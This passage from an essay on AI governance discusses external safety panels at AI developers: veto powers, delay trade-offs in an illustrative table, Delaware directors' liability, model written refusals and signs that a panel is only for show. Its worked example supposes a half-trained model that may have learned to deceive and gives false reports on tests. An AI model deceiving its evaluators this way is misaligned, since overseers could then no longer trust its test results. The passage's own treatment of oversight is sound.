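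**A veto** protects best against a reckless management. Committees that review medical research on people already have one. Under US federal rules, a university's officials can't approve a covered study that its review board has rejected. A veto would force a developer's management to take every objection seriously, but it would also give management a strong reason to appoint agreeable members and show them less. Members would have a reason to be cautious, because people would blame them for a disaster they had allowed, while few would hear about a good model they had stopped. After an accident, management could say that the panel had let the plan through.

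Whether a veto prevents enough mistakes to justify the delays it causes depends on how well the company tells good warnings from bad ones. In ten reviews a year, the same invented panel would raise an average of 0.4 correct warnings and 1.35 false alarms, with each false alarm causing a four-week delay.

| How the company treats warnings when it is free to ignore them | Extra delay under a veto | Extra mistakes prevented | Weeks of delay per extra mistake prevented |
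|---|---|---|---|
| Heeds 80% of correct warnings and 30% of false alarms | 3.8 weeks a year | 0.08 a year | 47 |
| Heeds half of each | 2.7 weeks a year | 0.20 a year | 13.5 |
| Heeds 30% of correct warnings and half of false alarms | 2.7 weeks a year | 0.28 a year | 9.6 |

Giving the panel a veto helps most when a company ignores correct warnings, perhaps because they concern its most valuable models, and helps little when the company already has good judgement. But the companies that would gain the most from a veto are also the least likely to grant it.

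The best combination for urgent decisions is probably comply or explain for all advice, plus the three-day delay when four members object. A determined management could still go ahead. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is good but that "law needs to be a backstop". A regulator with the power to halt a training run would have to answer to the public for using that power, whereas a six-member panel appointed by the company would not.

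### Directors' duties and liability

Company law affects which of these powers a developer can grant. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and Delaware law puts the board in charge. Under the business judgment rule, directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal stake can generally reject a panel's advice without breaching their duties, even if the decision turns out badly.

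Directors who follow advice have some protection too. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law covers those who rely in good faith on an expert's opinion, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care. A panel made up of the chief executive's friends might not meet that condition.

Ignoring a warning is legally riskier than considering and rejecting it. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors can be liable if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they knowingly disregard its reports. Shareholders rarely win such cases, but in 2019 the state's supreme court let one proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety.

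A panel would be good evidence that an AI developer's board had a system for learning about serious risks. But shareholders could cite each rejected written warning against the directors, and people harmed by the model could use it to argue that the company had foreseen the danger. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer advice by telephone or ask the panel to soften it. The panel should refuse, since a written warning with a reasoned reply protects directors better than an unanswered warning that several employees remember.

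A veto creates more legal problems. A board can't simply hand its authority to outsiders, so the company would probably have to write the veto into its charter. It could instead give the power to a committee of directors, as OpenAI has done with its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay releases. A court might also decide that outsiders who can block the company's decisions have some of a director's duties. Whatever power panel members have, the company should insure them and pay their legal costs if someone sues over their advice, because few people would risk their savings for a part-time fee.

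### What a written refusal should contain

"We value the panel's input and considered it carefully" complies with a duty to reply but tells the members nothing. A useful refusal states where the company disagrees and what would prove it wrong. Suppose that the panel estimated a 34% chance that the half-trained model had learned to deceive and advised waiting four weeks for the full experiments. The company could reply:

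> We will resume training on Thursday for seven days without waiting for the full experiments. We will save a copy of the model and will not use the model inside the company. We put the chance of deception at about 15%, because most of the false reports disappeared when we reworded the tests. The panel saw this result and gave it less weight than we do. The experiments will continue in the meantime, and we will stop training if the model gives false reports in seven or more of 200 standard runs. I made this decision and will report the results to the panel next Friday.

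The panel may still think the company is wrong, but it can see why they disagree. If the harm of deception is again put at 20 weeks, continuing has an expected loss of three weeks, less than the four weeks lost by waiting. The company's choice is therefore reasonable if its estimate is right. The members can use the following week to check that estimate, for instance by asking how many of the reworded tests closely resembled the model's training tasks.

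### Signs that the panel is decoration

Members may be slow to realise that the company wants only to use their names. They should first check whether it announced a launch, signed up customers or booked the computers before it called the panel. If it did, they are probably there to approve a decision already made. OpenAI's council was in roughly this position in January 2026, three months after Altman's post. Advice on how to carry out a decision can still be worthwhile, but the company should say that this is what it wants, and the panel should not count such advice as a review of the decision itself.

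A panel that sees only summaries is in a similar position to the aducanumab committee. The people who write a summary decide which disagreements to mention, and may leave one out without meaning to deceive anyone. In every review, the members should ask for the original records behind at least one important claim, and the secretary should note how long the company takes to provide them. The company may have a good reason to refuse once, but if it refuses in three reviews in a row, the members should tell the board that they can't vouch for the evidence.

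A panel that never disagrees with the company is harder to interpret. The company may be making good decisions, or it may have appointed people who dislike conflict. A panel that objects to 17.5% of plans on average would still raise no objections in ten reviews about 15% of the time, but in 20 reviews only about 2% of the time. After 20 agreements in a row, the secretary could repeat the blind test with old decisions, using a plan that turned out badly. If the panel approves that plan too, the appointments committee should look for different people. If the panel objects, the company may be sending it only easy cases.

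The last sign is that nobody answers the panel in writing. Management may thank the members and call their comments helpful, but the members may still not know whether anything changed. The secretary should list every recommendation, the date the company replied and what it then did. If the company hasn't replied to a recommendation by the time the panel publishes its notice, the notice should say so.
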